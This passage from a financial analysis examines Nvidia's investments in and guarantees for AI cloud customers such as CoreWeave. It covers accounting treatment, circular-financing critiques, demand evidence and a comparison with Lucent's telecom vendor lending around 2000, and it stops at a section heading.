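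### Where gains on customers' shares appear

Nvidia records gains and losses on its investments under "other income, net", not revenue. That line comes after operating profit in its accounts. If CoreWeave's share price fell by $10, Nvidia's 47.2 million shares would lose about $472 million in value. Nvidia's profit before tax would fall by that amount, but its revenue and operating profit wouldn't change.

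Nvidia made $23.7 billion on its shareholdings in the six months to July 2026, about 17 percent of its profit before tax. It spent $42.4 billion buying shares over the same period, and by the end it held stakes worth about $99 billion in public and private companies. Its net profit therefore depends partly on how the stock market values other companies, including customers of its own.

Nvidia reported that operating profit in the October quarter rose 22 percent from the previous quarter, to $77.5 billion, while net profit rose only 9 percent, to $65.3 billion. If its tax rate was still about 16.5 percent, other income was about $1 billion, compared with $7.8 billion the quarter before. Gains on shares had probably shrunk a great deal, yet revenue grew 20 percent, to $115.8 billion.

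Private companies are harder to value. Nvidia carries most of its stakes in them at cost and adjusts the value when a comparable transaction, such as a new funding round, provides a price. It recorded $4.9 billion of gains this way in the three months to July. A funding round is decent evidence of a company's value when independent investors set the price, but weaker evidence when Nvidia is one of the main buyers and has a commercial interest in the company's survival.

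### Why most of the promises are outside the balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a particular day. There are ordinary reasons for leaving most of Nvidia's commitments off it, although their size looks alarming next to the liabilities it does list. The maximum for Nvidia's guarantees is $108.5 billion, more than its liabilities of $91.3 billion at the end of July.

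When Nvidia agrees to buy computing from a cloud company for next year, neither owes the other anything yet because the service hasn't been delivered. Nvidia records the cost as it receives the service. Companies have to disclose large commitments of this kind, so the $36 billion appears in the notes to Nvidia's accounts.

Accounting rules are stricter for leases. Once a landlord makes a building available, the tenant has to record the present value of the future rent as a liability. The $20 billion of leases that Nvidia hopes to pass on will therefore start to appear on its balance sheet in fiscal 2028, unless other companies take them over first.

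Nvidia treats its lease guarantees for AI cloud companies as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone else defaults. Guarantees are recorded on the balance sheet at their estimated value, which is usually far below the maximum payment. As of July, Nvidia could have lost up to about $2.8 billion on its guarantees, after subtracting money held in escrow. A 10 percent chance of losing half of that, for example, would mean an expected loss of $140 million, or about 0.04 percent of Nvidia's $320 billion in assets. Nvidia didn't publish its estimate but called the value "not significant".

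This method is sound for a single guarantee in normal times. But the estimate depends on how likely defaults seem, so it stays low during a boom and jumps when the market falls. By then, Nvidia may have signed many more guarantees. The maximum exposure in the notes overstates the likely loss but gives an earlier warning, because it rises as soon as Nvidia signs a new guarantee.

### The round-trip allegation

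Some critics go beyond calling Nvidia's deals circular and allege "round-trip" revenue. In a round trip, a company gives money to a customer, the customer sends it back as payment for goods, and the company reports a sale although little of substance has changed hands. This is fraud if the companies do it to mislead investors.

The circular-financing allegation doesn't fit an AI cloud agreement under which other customers rent all the capacity. Nvidia then pays the cloud company nothing, and the company buys the chips with money from its lenders and customers.

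If Nvidia does pay for capacity, the rule on payments to customers requires it to get something distinct at a fair price. Computing capacity is clearly distinct, because Nvidia already buys such services for its large research programme. The 2026 market suggests the price would be fair too. CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25 percent in July, and cloud companies can withdraw capacity from Nvidia when others offer more. They would have no reason to do so if Nvidia were paying an inflated rate. Nvidia expects to pay very little for the rest of fiscal 2027, which suggests that cloud companies do prefer other customers.

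The harder case is a future glut. Suppose Nvidia agreed in 2026 to pay the market rate of $2 an hour for a GPU, and the rate has dropped to $1 by 2030. Nvidia then pays twice the market rate for capacity it may not need. Accountants generally judge whether a price is fair by the value at the time of the deal, so Nvidia would take the loss in 2030 rather than go back and reduce its reported 2026 chip sales.

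The critics' strongest argument is about this timing, and it doesn't require Nvidia to have broken any rules. Nvidia reports a chip sale immediately, but it may report the cost of the promise that helped secure the sale years later, or never. Its revenue in a boom can therefore be genuine and still make the business look safer than it is. How much this matters depends on how many sales needed such a promise.

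Outsiders can't fully check whether Nvidia follows the rule, because it doesn't publish the rates in its AI cloud agreements or its estimates of their fair value, though auditors can see both. The CoreWeave shares are easy to value because they trade publicly. The rule is much harder to apply to private AI companies that buy Nvidia's chips and also sell it shares, because nobody can say with much confidence what those shares are worth. If Nvidia paid $10 billion for a stake worth $8 billion, it should treat the extra $2 billion as a discount on chips.

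Another check is whether customers pay, because invented sales tend to leave unpaid bills. Nvidia normally expects payment shortly after delivery, though it has given customers with good credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay for some large purchases. At the end of July 2026, customers owed it $63.1 billion, equal to about 60 days of sales, up from 53 days in October 2025. Customers were taking about a week longer to pay, which is worth watching but a small change for a company whose quarterly sales had grown by about 70 percent in between.

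## Does Nvidia's money create the demand for its chips?

Many critics of Nvidia's deals with CoreWeave accept that the chips are real and that customers pay for them, but doubt that Nvidia would sell nearly as many if it stopped investing in its customers and guaranteeing their income and rent. Sales that depend on such support can still comply with all accounting rules.

### The critics' argument

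Different critics supply different steps of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Nvidia gives money or credit support to companies that buy or rent its chips.
2. With that support, they use many more chips than they otherwise would.
3. The people and businesses that use the resulting AI don't pay enough to cover what it costs.
4. Part of Nvidia's sales will therefore disappear once investors stop making up the difference.

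Nobody disputes that Nvidia supports its customers. Jacobides (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but his departure exposed something*, calls the CoreWeave guarantee an example of how Nvidia "helps finance demand for its chips". Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, describes circular financing as "a pathway to recognized revenues", meaning that a deal announced now leads to a data centre and then a chip sale. Neither writer thinks such financing is necessarily bad.

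The harsher critics question whether the final customers pay enough. Just before CoreWeave's stock market listing, Zitron (2025) wrote in *CoreWeave Is A Time Bomb* that he had come across few companies "as rotten", and called the listing the biggest yet from a "hype bubble" in generative AI. Dayen (2026), in *The Week AI Blinked?*, argues that AI may be a fabulous technology but is "an unprofitable business". He cites Character.AI, a chatbot company that had 12 million active users but exorbitant computing costs. The economist Dean Baker (2026) makes a similar point about CoreWeave in *Is CoreWeave’s Very Bad Week the Beginning of the End*. He argues that a company that pays more than 16 percent to borrow doesn't have much of a business model, though only some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded that much.

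The conclusion holds only if Nvidia's support leads to extra purchases and end users don't pay enough for the results. If the support leads to extra purchases but users pay well, Nvidia has done what a car maker does when it lends to car buyers. If users don't pay enough but the purchases would have happened anyway, Nvidia's sales will eventually fall, but its financing won't have caused the excess.

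Jacobides gives a good reason why extra sales can be sound. Several companies may all gain if they invest together, yet each has reason to wait for the others. Suppose a landowner, a power company and a cloud company must each spend $100 million on a data centre. Each gets back $120 million if all three go ahead, but if one holds back, the other two lose $60 million each. All three might sensibly wait forever. If Nvidia promises to cover those losses, they can all invest, nobody claims on the promise, and Nvidia sells the chips. Those sales would not have happened without Nvidia's promise, but users' payments make them worthwhile. Jacobides, too, holds that only repeat business at prices that cover equipment, electricity and financing justifies the next data centre.

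### Share prices are a separate matter

Maureen Tkacik's investigation in the *American Prospect* makes a different claim that is easy to confuse with this one. In the passage Heer quotes, she links Nvidia's purchases to CoreWeave's share price, not to Nvidia's sales. The shares rose each time Nvidia's support became public and fell in between because of insider sales, a failed merger with the data centre company Core Scientific and a construction delay.

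That sequence supports Tkacik's claim fairly well, and a later event supports it better. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in autumn 2026, and on 23 November Nvidia announced his return. Jacobides reports that shares in CoreWeave and in Nebius, another AI cloud company that Nvidia has invested in, rose by more than a fifth. At CoreWeave's mid-November share price, a fifth of the company was worth about $6 billion, three times what Nvidia had paid for its new shares in January. CoreWeave's machines and contracts had not changed. Investors evidently placed great value on who runs CoreWeave's supplier, though they may simply have felt better about AI in general.

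The resignation had barely affected Nvidia's own sales. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the results the company announced while Huang was away.

Tkacik is less convincing when she calls the $87 a share that Nvidia paid in January "eye-popping". That was 6 percent below the market price, so Nvidia didn't push the shares up by overpaying. Her comparison with the mortgage crisis also has limits. In *How the Biggest Financial Crisis Bond Villain Masterminded the AI Bubble*, Tkacik (2026) recounts how Magnetar, later one of CoreWeave's main backers, bought risky mortgage debt that others were growing wary of, which helped keep subprime lending going after house prices had stopped rising. Magnetar also bet against such debt. Nvidia's support could prolong a borrowing boom in a similar way. But Magnetar had arranged to profit from failure, whereas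 Nvidia would lose money if CoreWeave failed, because it owns CoreWeave's shares and has guaranteed some of its income.

A high share price can lead to chip purchases, because it lets a company raise the same amount by selling fewer shares. CoreWeave raised $1 billion from Jane Street by selling 9.2 million shares, but at the mid-November price it would have had to sell 17.4 million. CoreWeave's chip buying doesn't follow its share price closely, though. It raised its spending plans for 2026 to as much as $39 billion in a period when its shares lost more than half their value.

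Nvidia's effect on CoreWeave's borrowing costs is harder to see. CoreWeave's bonds rallied after the January purchase, but by autumn investors were demanding higher yields than they had before the purchase. Nvidia's backing may have kept yields from rising further.

### What Huang and Intrator answer

When critics called the January share purchase circular, Huang replied that the idea was "ridiculous". Capacity reports that he told an interviewer such investments are "a small percentage" of what the companies must eventually raise. This is a good answer to the claim that Nvidia is giving CoreWeave the money to buy its chips, because Nvidia's $2 billion was about a tenth of the roughly $20 billion that CoreWeave raised from lenders and shareholders in the first half of 2026. CoreWeave will need far more for its plans to 2030.

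It doesn't answer people who think a small investment can bring in much larger sums from others. Huang went further in that direction at a Goldman Sachs technology conference in September 2026. He asked whether putting in $1 and getting $100 back was circular financing, and said that if so, Nvidia should do more of it, according to 董's Chinese-language report of the event, *高盛TMT大会第三天*.

A hundredfold return in sales is far too high an estimate for CoreWeave. Nvidia has paid about $2.35 billion for its CoreWeave shares, so that return would be $235 billion. CoreWeave's books valued all its property and equipment at $46.7 billion in mid-2026, about 20 times Nvidia's investment, and that includes buildings and other companies' products.

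Even where the ratio is that high, it shows only that other people's money pays for the chips, not that they would have supplied it without Nvidia's $1.

Huang's better argument concerns end users. He said that before Nvidia invests, it checks that the company has real contracts that will bring in revenue, and that he had seen such contracts worth $100 billion in total. Intrator offers the same defence when he says CoreWeave never expands beyond its contracts. His public comment on the January investment, which Capacity quotes, was about AI moving into hospitals, factories and finance. That comment is about future users and doesn't address who funds CoreWeave's existing customers.

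Contracts are evidence of demand because somebody other than Nvidia has promised to pay. But a contract with Meta and one with a start-up that depends on investors' money can look the same in a backlog.

Goldman's researchers also reject the label "circular financing." They see Nvidia's guarantees as seed money for a wider industry, and think the scale of the returns and the variety of investors don't fit the definition. But Goldman has a stake in the answer because it is one of the firms working with Nvidia on the plan to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Its chief executive, David Solomon, joined Huang on CNBC in August to present the plan.

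Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Circular Financing, and One Company in the Middle of It*, proposes a useful test: circular financing becomes a problem when nobody outside the circle sets the prices inside it. It argues that most finance is circular, since a bank that lends for a house holds a claim on the house. CoreWeave does reasonably well on this test. Its shares trade publicly, independent lenders set the rates on its loans, and Microsoft and Meta can bargain over what they pay for computing. Private AI developers that take Nvidia's money have a harder time passing, because the few investors who set their share prices often sell them things too.

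Another interpretation is that Nvidia wants to secure a sales channel. Parekh sees the AI cloud companies as Huang's answer to the problem that Nvidia's biggest customers also design their own chips. On his account, Nvidia would support CoreWeave even if doing so did not increase total demand for its chips, because it cares who owns the machines. Jacobides adds that the support makes Nvidia harder to bypass, because a cloud company thinking of switching to another maker's chips must consider who would then finance it.

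### Measuring the money against Nvidia's sales

The size of Nvidia's investments looks very different depending on which ones are counted:

| What Nvidia bought | Amount | Nvidia's revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave shares, January 2026 | $2.0 billion | $215.9 billion (fiscal 2026) | 0.9% |
| All shares, first half of fiscal 2026 | $1.2 billion | $90.8 billion | 1.4% |
| All shares, first half of fiscal 2027 | $42.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 24% |

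*What AI bubble?* (Gerut, 2026) gives the annual revenue, and Nvidia's August report gives the half-year figures. Nvidia paid for the CoreWeave shares two days before fiscal 2026 ended, so the $42.4 billion doesn't include that purchase.

CoreWeave alone can't account for much of Nvidia's business. Even if the $2 billion supported $10 billion of equipment, all of it bought from Nvidia, that would be a little over 2 percent of the roughly $424 billion in sales that Nvidia expects in fiscal 2027.

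The 24 percent figure is more serious because it weakens the general defence that Nvidia's investments are small, which was true a year earlier. But it doesn't mean that 24 percent of Nvidia's sales were paid for with its own money. The total includes shares in suppliers and other companies that may buy few or no Nvidia chips. Nvidia owns shares, for example, in the chipmaker Intel and the data-centre developer SB Energy. Customers also spend investors' money on wages, electricity and buildings, often over several years. Nvidia also sold $7.2 billion of shares in the same six months, which brings net spending to about 20 percent of revenue.

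The ratio can also understate Nvidia's influence, because it leaves out guarantees, on which Nvidia may never spend anything, and the loans a customer can raise once it has more equity. So the share of sales that depends on Nvidia's support could be higher or lower than 24 percent.

Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reports that Nvidia spent more than $70 billion on deals in fiscal 2026, but that total is probably a misleading measure of its support for other companies. It includes $40.6 billion spent on marketable securities, a category that almost certainly includes bonds, which companies buy to store spare cash. At the end of that year Nvidia held $39.1 billion of marketable debt and only $12.9 billion of listed shares. The $17.5 billion it spent on private securities, about 8 percent of that year's revenue, is a better measure of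 that support.

Nvidia's direct investments in AI cloud companies can have supported only a modest part of its recent sales to customers other than the largest cloud and internet companies. Parekh, citing The Information, puts these investments at more than $7 billion, including money Nvidia has promised but not yet paid. If every dollar supported $5 of equipment, $7 billion would support $35 billion. The investments built up over several years, while Nvidia sold these customers about $40 billion in the July quarter and another $47.5 billion in the October quarter.

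The promises to buy unsold capacity could matter about as much. Under the July schedule, they would cost Nvidia at most $8 billion in any one year. If $1 billion of equipment rents for $320 million a year, an invented but plausible figure, $8 billion a year would cover the rent on $25 billion of equipment. That $25 billion is about 6 percent of Nvidia's expected revenue for fiscal 2027, though the cloud companies will buy the equipment over more than one year. Lenders might finance more equipment if they needed only part of the rent guaranteed.

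The guarantees for OpenAI's campus in Ohio are much larger, but they start too late to explain sales in 2026. They could explain why Nvidia and its shareholders expect high sales later.

Growth is where the critics' case looks strongest. Nvidia sorts its data centre customers into two groups, and secwatch.observer gives the October quarter's sales for both. The year-earlier figures follow from the growth rates:

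| Customers | October 2025 quarter | October 2026 quarter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cloud and internet companies | $35 billion | $60.1 billion | $25 billion |
| AI clouds, industry and other businesses | $16 billion | $47.5 billion | $31 billion |

Most of Nvidia's sales go to rich companies, but the smaller customer group, which includes the AI cloud companies, supplied about 56 percent of the recent growth. Nvidia has been investing in companies in this group and providing guarantees. This doesn't prove that Nvidia's support caused the growth, because the group also includes manufacturers and other businesses that need no help, and Nvidia would naturally invest in customers it expected to grow.

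### Who finally pays CoreWeave

CoreWeave's large customers get their money from quite different places:

| Customer | Payments or commitment | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about $3.4 billion of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 | Its own profits |
| Meta | up to $14.2 billion, signed in September 2025 | Its own profits, mainly from advertising |
| Jane Street | about $6 billion, signed by April 2026 | Its trading profits |
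| OpenAI | up to $22.4 billion, signed in 2025 | Its customers and its investors, including Nvidia |
| Nvidia | up to $6.3 billion, signed in September 2025 | Nvidia, for capacity that others don't take |

Microsoft supplied nearly two-thirds of all the revenue CoreWeave had earned by the end of 2025. Microsoft can pay CoreWeave without Nvidia's help, so most of CoreWeave's early growth depended on money that did not come from Nvidia.

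The closest thing to a literal circle was "Project Osprey", an earlier $1.3 billion deal under which, according to Parekh, Nvidia rented its own chips back from CoreWeave. He also confirms that Nvidia was CoreWeave's second-largest customer around that time, though its payments were far too small to keep the business going.

CoreWeave's backlog comes from a more varied set of customers than its past revenue. If OpenAI and Nvidia have signed nothing further, their commitments make up slightly less than 22 percent of the $132.5 billion that CoreWeave had under contract in late 2026, because OpenAI has already used some of its capacity. The rest isn't all as secure as Meta's part, since CoreWeave's other customers include younger AI companies that may also depend on investors.

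Only part of the money OpenAI pays CoreWeave comes from Nvidia. In a hypothetical example, OpenAI gets 60 percent of its cash from customers and 40 percent from investors, and Nvidia supplies a quarter of the investors' money. Nvidia would then fund 10 percent of each bill OpenAI pays, or $100 million of a $1 billion CoreWeave bill. Nvidia's influence could still be greater if other investors put money into OpenAI because Nvidia had done so.

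Spending by Microsoft and Meta isn't perfect evidence of demand either. Microsoft sells computing to OpenAI, so it may have rented some of CoreWeave's machines for a customer that Nvidia now helps to fund. Meta's contract shows that it wants the computing and will spend its own money on it, but not that the spending will pay off. Meta can pay from its advertising profits for years even if its AI products earn little, though its shareholders could eventually ask it to stop.

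The sorting also can't show how many extra chips Nvidia sold. If Microsoft would otherwise have bought the same chips itself, Nvidia's early support for CoreWeave changed who owned them but not how many Nvidia sold, as the sales-channel interpretation suggests.

### Whether AI's users pay enough

Rental prices are some of the best evidence of demand, because a cloud company can't raise them for long if its machines sit idle. CoreWeave raised its prices in 2026 for old chips as well as new, and other companies describe a similar shortage. At the Goldman conference, executives from several companies said that shortages of computing power, electricity and data centre space, rather than weak demand, were holding AI back. They expected this to last until 2028.

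The increase in rents makes it very unlikely that CoreWeave has been filling data centres with unwanted chips, as some critics argue. When Nvidia helps a cloud company buy chips, it adds to the supply of computing for rent, so rents should have fallen if it had helped to build more than users wanted. But higher rents are only weak evidence that the people renting the chips can afford them in the long run. When Nvidia invests in an AI developer, it adds to the money available for renting, and developers with plenty of investors' cash could bid up rents even if their own products lose money.

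AI developers' revenue is better evidence of demand, since it comes from users and not from investors. Fortune reported in a May 2026 headline that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had grown 80-fold in a single quarter and was renting a data centre from Elon Musk to cope. The 80-fold figure is presumably an annualised rate, since a company that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year. Nvidia also owns shares in Anthropic, but its investment covers Anthropic's costs and doesn't count as revenue. Nvidia's money may have helped Anthropic serve those users sooner, for example by paying for computers.

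Nvidia (2026) contrasts the arrival of several such companies with 2025, when "one lab alone was driving the buildout". This is an awkward admission, because Nvidia signed the CoreWeave guarantee during that period. Demand now comes from more developers, which makes Nvidia safer. But the newer demand may not be independent of Nvidia, because Nvidia has invested in several of the large developers.

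Dayen objects that revenue can grow quickly while costs grow faster. Gerut reports that Huang answered investors in February by saying that "compute is revenues", because companies can't produce the text and other output they sell without computing power. That explains why an AI developer needs chips, but it doesn't show that the output sells for more than the chips cost.

For ordinary businesses, Jacobides gives evidence on both sides. He cites a study by Hao He and colleagues of 802 software developers, in which proposed code changes per developer roughly doubled after the company brought in AI tools, as did the work for each reviewer. The tools clearly changed what people did, but more code doesn't automatically become a better product that someone will pay for. Competition may then force companies to pass their savings on to customers, leaving less profit to spend on AI.

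Greg Emerson and colleagues at the BCG Institute estimate that, outside China, the planned data centres would need about $2.6 trillion a year of spending on AI by 2030. Businesses would have to supply $1.8 trillion of it, including about $940 billion on top of their existing technology budgets. Emerson and colleagues expect that as AI gets cheaper, people will find enough new uses for it to make this possible. Because the estimate is for 2030, a sceptic can accept that demand in 2026 is real and still think the industry is building too much.

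Cape Fear Advisors calculates that in the first half of 2026, CoreWeave's working machines produced cash equal to 8.968 percent a year of the money invested in them, slightly less than the 9.12 percent cost of the company's newest debt. The difference is about $15 million a year on $10 billion of equipment, and prices rose afterwards, in July. Repaying the loans is the larger problem. With those repayments included, Cape Fear Advisors puts the shortfall at $2 billion to $5 billion a year, which CoreWeave has to cover with new borrowing, new shares or customers' advance payments. CoreWeave's chip buying therefore depends on outside money, but Nvidia supplied only a small part of it.

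### Extra sales during a shortage

Huang told the Goldman conference that supply limits Nvidia's growth. He expected revenue to grow about 70 percent in the following year and said it would grow faster if Nvidia could get more parts and its customers could get more power and buildings. If Nvidia can already sell every chip it makes, helping one customer buy more means another customer gets fewer.

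Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips. Buyers who need no help want 110, and cloud companies with Nvidia's support want another 20. Nvidia sells 100 with or without the support. If the unsupported buyers wanted only 90, it would sell 90 without the support and 100 with it, so the support would add 10 sales, although it went to customers who wanted 20 chips. In general:

extra sales = the smaller of supply and total demand − the smaller of supply and unsupported demand

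By this reasoning, Nvidia's support may have had almost no effect on its sales in 2026, even if some customers could never have bought chips without it. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with a shortage. Its inventories rose from $21.4 billion to $31.6 billion between January and July, only slightly faster than its quarterly sales, so unsold chips don't seem to have been piling up.

Critics have two decent answers. First, the shortage itself may depend on Nvidia's money, if the developers and cloud companies it funds account for the excess demand. Nobody outside these companies can measure how much demand there would be without Nvidia's support, because investors, lenders and customers all made their decisions knowing that Nvidia was involved. Second, Nvidia's support could add many sales once more chips arrive, even if it adds none during a shortage. Nvidia has promised its suppliers $390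 billion, partly based on what it expects customers to buy, and some of those customers will need its help.

If a shortage of powered data centres is holding back sales, a guarantee from Nvidia that gets another one built can add to sales even while chips are scarce. That would be useful if tenants are waiting.

The support probably matters most for smaller companies. Parekh reports that in June 2026 Nvidia agreed to back the Australian company Firmus's purchase of about $15 billion of server racks, with at least 170,000 GPUs. That autumn investors balked at Firmus's planned stock market listing, which suggests that it could not have financed such an order on the same terms by itself. If the racks attract paying customers, Nvidia will have spotted good business that investors missed; otherwise, these will be the kind of sales that critics describe.

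CoreWeave may be a fairer test, because it is larger and has other sources of money. Huang said in October that CoreWeave wouldn't need another Nvidia backstop, according to Parekh. If CoreWeave keeps buying chips at the same pace without new support, its earlier purchases probably didn't depend much on Nvidia either. However, Intrator expects hardware partners such as Nvidia to help supply the capital for 2027, so CoreWeave may never have to buy chips without that support.

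## The comparison with telecom equipment lending around 2000

Critics who expect Nvidia's support for its customers to end badly often point to the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Makers of telephone and internet equipment lent young companies money to buy their products. When many of the borrowers went bankrupt, the makers lost loans and orders at about the same time.

### Loans for new telephone companies

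A 1996 US law opened local telephone service to competition, and new carriers began building networks to take customers from the regional monopolies. They needed switches, radio links and fibre-optic gear long before they had many subscribers. Lucent Technologies, which AT&T spun off in 1996, was the world's largest maker of telecom equipment and offered carriers loans along with the machines. According to Tech Monitor, Lucent was the most aggressive among lenders that included Nortel and Motorola.

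Estimates of Lucent's lending usually count all the credit it had promised. The *Lucent Technologies Research Report*, which quotes the company's annual report, gives about $6.7 billion at the end of September 2000. *Circular Financing*, by the investor Tunguz (2025), gives $8.1 billion, or 24 percent of that year's sales of $33.6 billion. The lower figure is 20 percent of sales. The higher one may include Lucent's guarantees of loans from other lenders.

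Customers hadn't drawn all this money. Lucent had offered Leap Wireless a $1.35 billion credit line, but Leap owed only $111 million of it in 2001, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Nortel, a Canadian rival, had $4.1 billion of credit commitments at the end of 2000 and cut them to $2.8 billion within three months. Nortel had extended $150 million in credit to NETtel, a carrier that went bankrupt in October 2000. By December the best offer for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million, or 14 cents per dollar of Nortel's credit.

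### Winstar and Lucent

Winstar Communications provided phone and internet service over short-range radio links. It had a five-year supply agreement with Lucent, which committed $2 billion to finance Winstar's purchases.

In May 2000 the two companies signed a new credit agreement. The borrower was a separate company, WVF-I LLC, and Lucent administered the loan, according to Justia's *Credit Agreement* (2000). CoreWeave also borrows through separate companies, but Nvidia doesn't appear in the published terms of those loans. If Lucent came to doubt the borrower and stopped lending, it would also lose a buyer, a problem a bank wouldn't have.

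Lucent's staff were under pressure to report sales. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2005), alleged that a Winstar officer helped a Lucent employee disguise the timing of a side agreement, a private promise outside the main contract. According to the SEC, this led Lucent to wrongly record a software sale to Winstar at the end of September 2000.

By April 2001 Winstar couldn't pay the interest on its debts. Lucent gave it several extensions within a week and a half but refused to lend a final $90 million. Winstar then missed about $75 million of interest payments, filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion, claiming that Lucent had broken their supply agreement (Gregson, 2001, *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing*). Lucent wrote off $700 million.

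Lucent risked $700 million by refusing Winstar another $90 million, but the extra loan might only have delayed the bankruptcy and raised the loss to $790 million. Winstar depended on Lucent for financing, and Lucent was itself short of money, partly because of customers like Winstar. Lucent had needed $6.5 billion of new financing that February to get through the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing*.

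### How the loans and orders disappeared together

The new carriers borrowed on forecasts of how many customers they would win and how much traffic those customers would send. Forecasts that looked reasonable individually could be impossible in combination. If ten carriers each build enough capacity to serve 20 percent of a city's offices, together they build twice what the city can use. Tunguz puts the industry's overbuilding between 1996 and 2001 at $60 billion.

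A carrier with too few customers could survive for a while by borrowing more, which hid the problem until investors stopped funding it. Tunguz reports that new carriers could still raise billions of dollars in January 2001 but nothing by April. Forty-seven of them went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003.

Suppose a supplier spends $60 million making equipment, sells it to a carrier for $100 million and lends the carrier the full price. The supplier reports a profit of $40 million. If the carrier fails before repaying anything and the equipment resells for 14 cents on the dollar, the supplier recovers $14 million of the $60 million it spent, a loss of $46 million. It also loses the $100 million order it expected the next year. Other carriers can buy the failed carrier's equipment cheaply, so they need less from the supplier too.

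Lucent's sales were already falling before Winstar failed. In the last quarter of 2000 they dropped 26 percent from a year earlier, to $5.84 billion. Deborah Hopkins, the finance chief, cited "a more selective vendor financing" programme as one reason, according to Internet News. Henry Schacht, the chief executive, also cited the change in financing in Internet News' *Lucent Makes $780 Million Correction*, along with weak demand from the new carriers and lower spending by established ones. Lucent's own managers thus said that some sales had depended on its lending. Nobody has evidence this direct about Nvidia, which has so far increased its support each year.

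Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 and 2002 financial years, then recovered a net $223 million in 2003. Lost orders were a much bigger problem. Lucent's annual revenue fell from $33.6 billion in 2000 to $11.8 billion in 2002, and the businesses it sold or spun off don't account for most of the drop. The accounting fraud was smaller than either. The SEC found $1.148 billion of manipulated revenue, about 3 percent of sales in 2000, so honest accounts would have revealed the trouble earlier but wouldn't have prevented it.

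Investors had several warnings about Lucent. From late 1999 the company announced four times that it would miss its financial targets, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Its shares fell from a peak of $71.25 in March 2000 to $6.30 in December 2001, according to Treasury & Risk (2002). Its credit rating was less of a warning, because it was still investment grade in December 2000.

### Nvidia and CoreWeave beside Lucent and the carriers

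| | Lucent and the new carriers | Nvidia and CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's main support | Loans | Shares and a capacity guarantee |
| Supplier's cash from operations | $304 million in fiscal 2000 | $74.4 billion in six months to July 2026 |
| Capacity in use | Carriers built far more than they could sell | CoreWeave was nearly sold out in 2026 |
| Customer's expected income | Largely forecasts of new subscribers | Mostly take-or-pay contracts lasting several years |
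| Life of the equipment | Decades for fibre, less for electronics | Six years in CoreWeave's accounts |

Nvidia bought shares in CoreWeave, so CoreWeave can't default on that money as Winstar could on its loans from Lucent, because it doesn't have to repay it. But shares are riskier for Nvidia than a loan would be.

Lucent lent money during the boom, when carriers bought equipment, whereas Nvidia would pay under its capacity guarantee mainly in a slump, when CoreWeave couldn't find other customers. This timing is better for CoreWeave, which would get help when it most needed it, but Nvidia would have to find the cash while its own sales were probably falling.

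The strongest objection to the comparison is that Nvidia can afford far larger losses than Lucent could. Nvidia's agreements covering unsold capacity, leases for other companies and guarantees came to about $165 billion in August 2026, or 54 percent of its sales over the previous year. That is more than twice Lucent's ratio, mainly because of the guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio campus. But at the pace of early 2026, Nvidia's operating cash flow would cover the whole amount in about 13 months, whereas Lucent would have needed 27 years to cover its commitments at its fiscal 2000 pace.

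Not all of that cash flow is spare, and it would shrink in a slump. In the six months to July, Nvidia spent $88 billion on dividends, buybacks and other companies' shares, which was more than its operations brought in. It also borrowed $25 billion in June. Still, $39 billion of the spending went on buybacks, which Nvidia could stop at any time, whereas Lucent had no such cushion when it sought $6.5 billion.

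Nvidia also keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products, and other lenders provide most of CoreWeave's money. Unlike the supplier in the example, Nvidia would therefore be very unlikely to lose money on its past sales if its customer, CoreWeave, went bankrupt.

Some popular evidence about idle capacity is weak. Tunguz writes that fibre networks used less than 0.002 percent of their capacity in 2000 and that their speeds could rise 60,000-fold. The two figures are probably the same estimate, since one part in 60,000 is 0.0017 percent. If so, the estimate compares traffic with what the fibre could carry using future electronics, so it is little help in judging how much of the installed equipment was idle. The bankruptcies and the low bid for NETtel are better evidence of a glut.

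The contrast with AI computing holds even without that figure. Nvidia (2025) reported that GPUs at cloud companies were "sold out" in November 2025, and CoreWeave raised prices in 2026. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in August that the company could double its revenue the following year if it had enough supply, according to Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026). Lucent's sales, by contrast, were already falling when its customers began to fail in large numbers.

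CoreWeave's take-or-pay contracts are an improvement on the carriers' forecasts, but they still depend on forecasts, because Meta and OpenAI decide how much computing to reserve by predicting what their own users will want. These companies could make the carriers' mistake of each expecting to win the same customers. CoreWeave would then suffer later than Winstar did, when contracts ended or a weaker customer ran out of money.

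GPUs are worse collateral than fibre because they become outdated much sooner. Tunguz cites an estimate from an unnamed Google engineer that heavily used GPUs last only one to three years. CoreWeave's customers are still renting six-year-old chips, so the estimate is too low as a general rule. But a lender that seized a warehouse of ageing GPUs in a glut could easily recover very little. The short life also has an advantage for Nvidia, because orders could recover sooner as surplus GPUs wore out or became too costly to run. Carriers had little reason to lay more fibre because their surplus could stay useful for decades.

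Tunguz also warns that Nvidia relies on fewer customers than Lucent did, with two supplying 39 percent of its revenue in mid-2025 compared with 23 percent for Lucent's top two. This comparison is less useful than it looks because Nvidia counts direct customers, which include manufacturers that build servers for many buyers. A year later, only one direct customer supplied more than 10 percent of quarterly revenue, at 16 percent.

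Despite these differences, Nvidia could still lose its investments and its orders at the same time. Its CoreWeave shares cost about $2.35 billion, and the guarantee as first signed could cost $6.3 billion. Together, these equal about three weeks of Nvidia's operating cash flow. But a slump that severe would also hit other AI cloud companies. The customer group that includes them bought $47.5 billion of Nvidia's products in the October 2026 quarter, so a one-fifth drop in those orders would cut Nvidia's sales by $9.5 billion a quarter. Like Lucent, Nvidia would probably lose more from the missing orders than from the financial support it gave its customers.

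### Nvidia's denial and what its filings show

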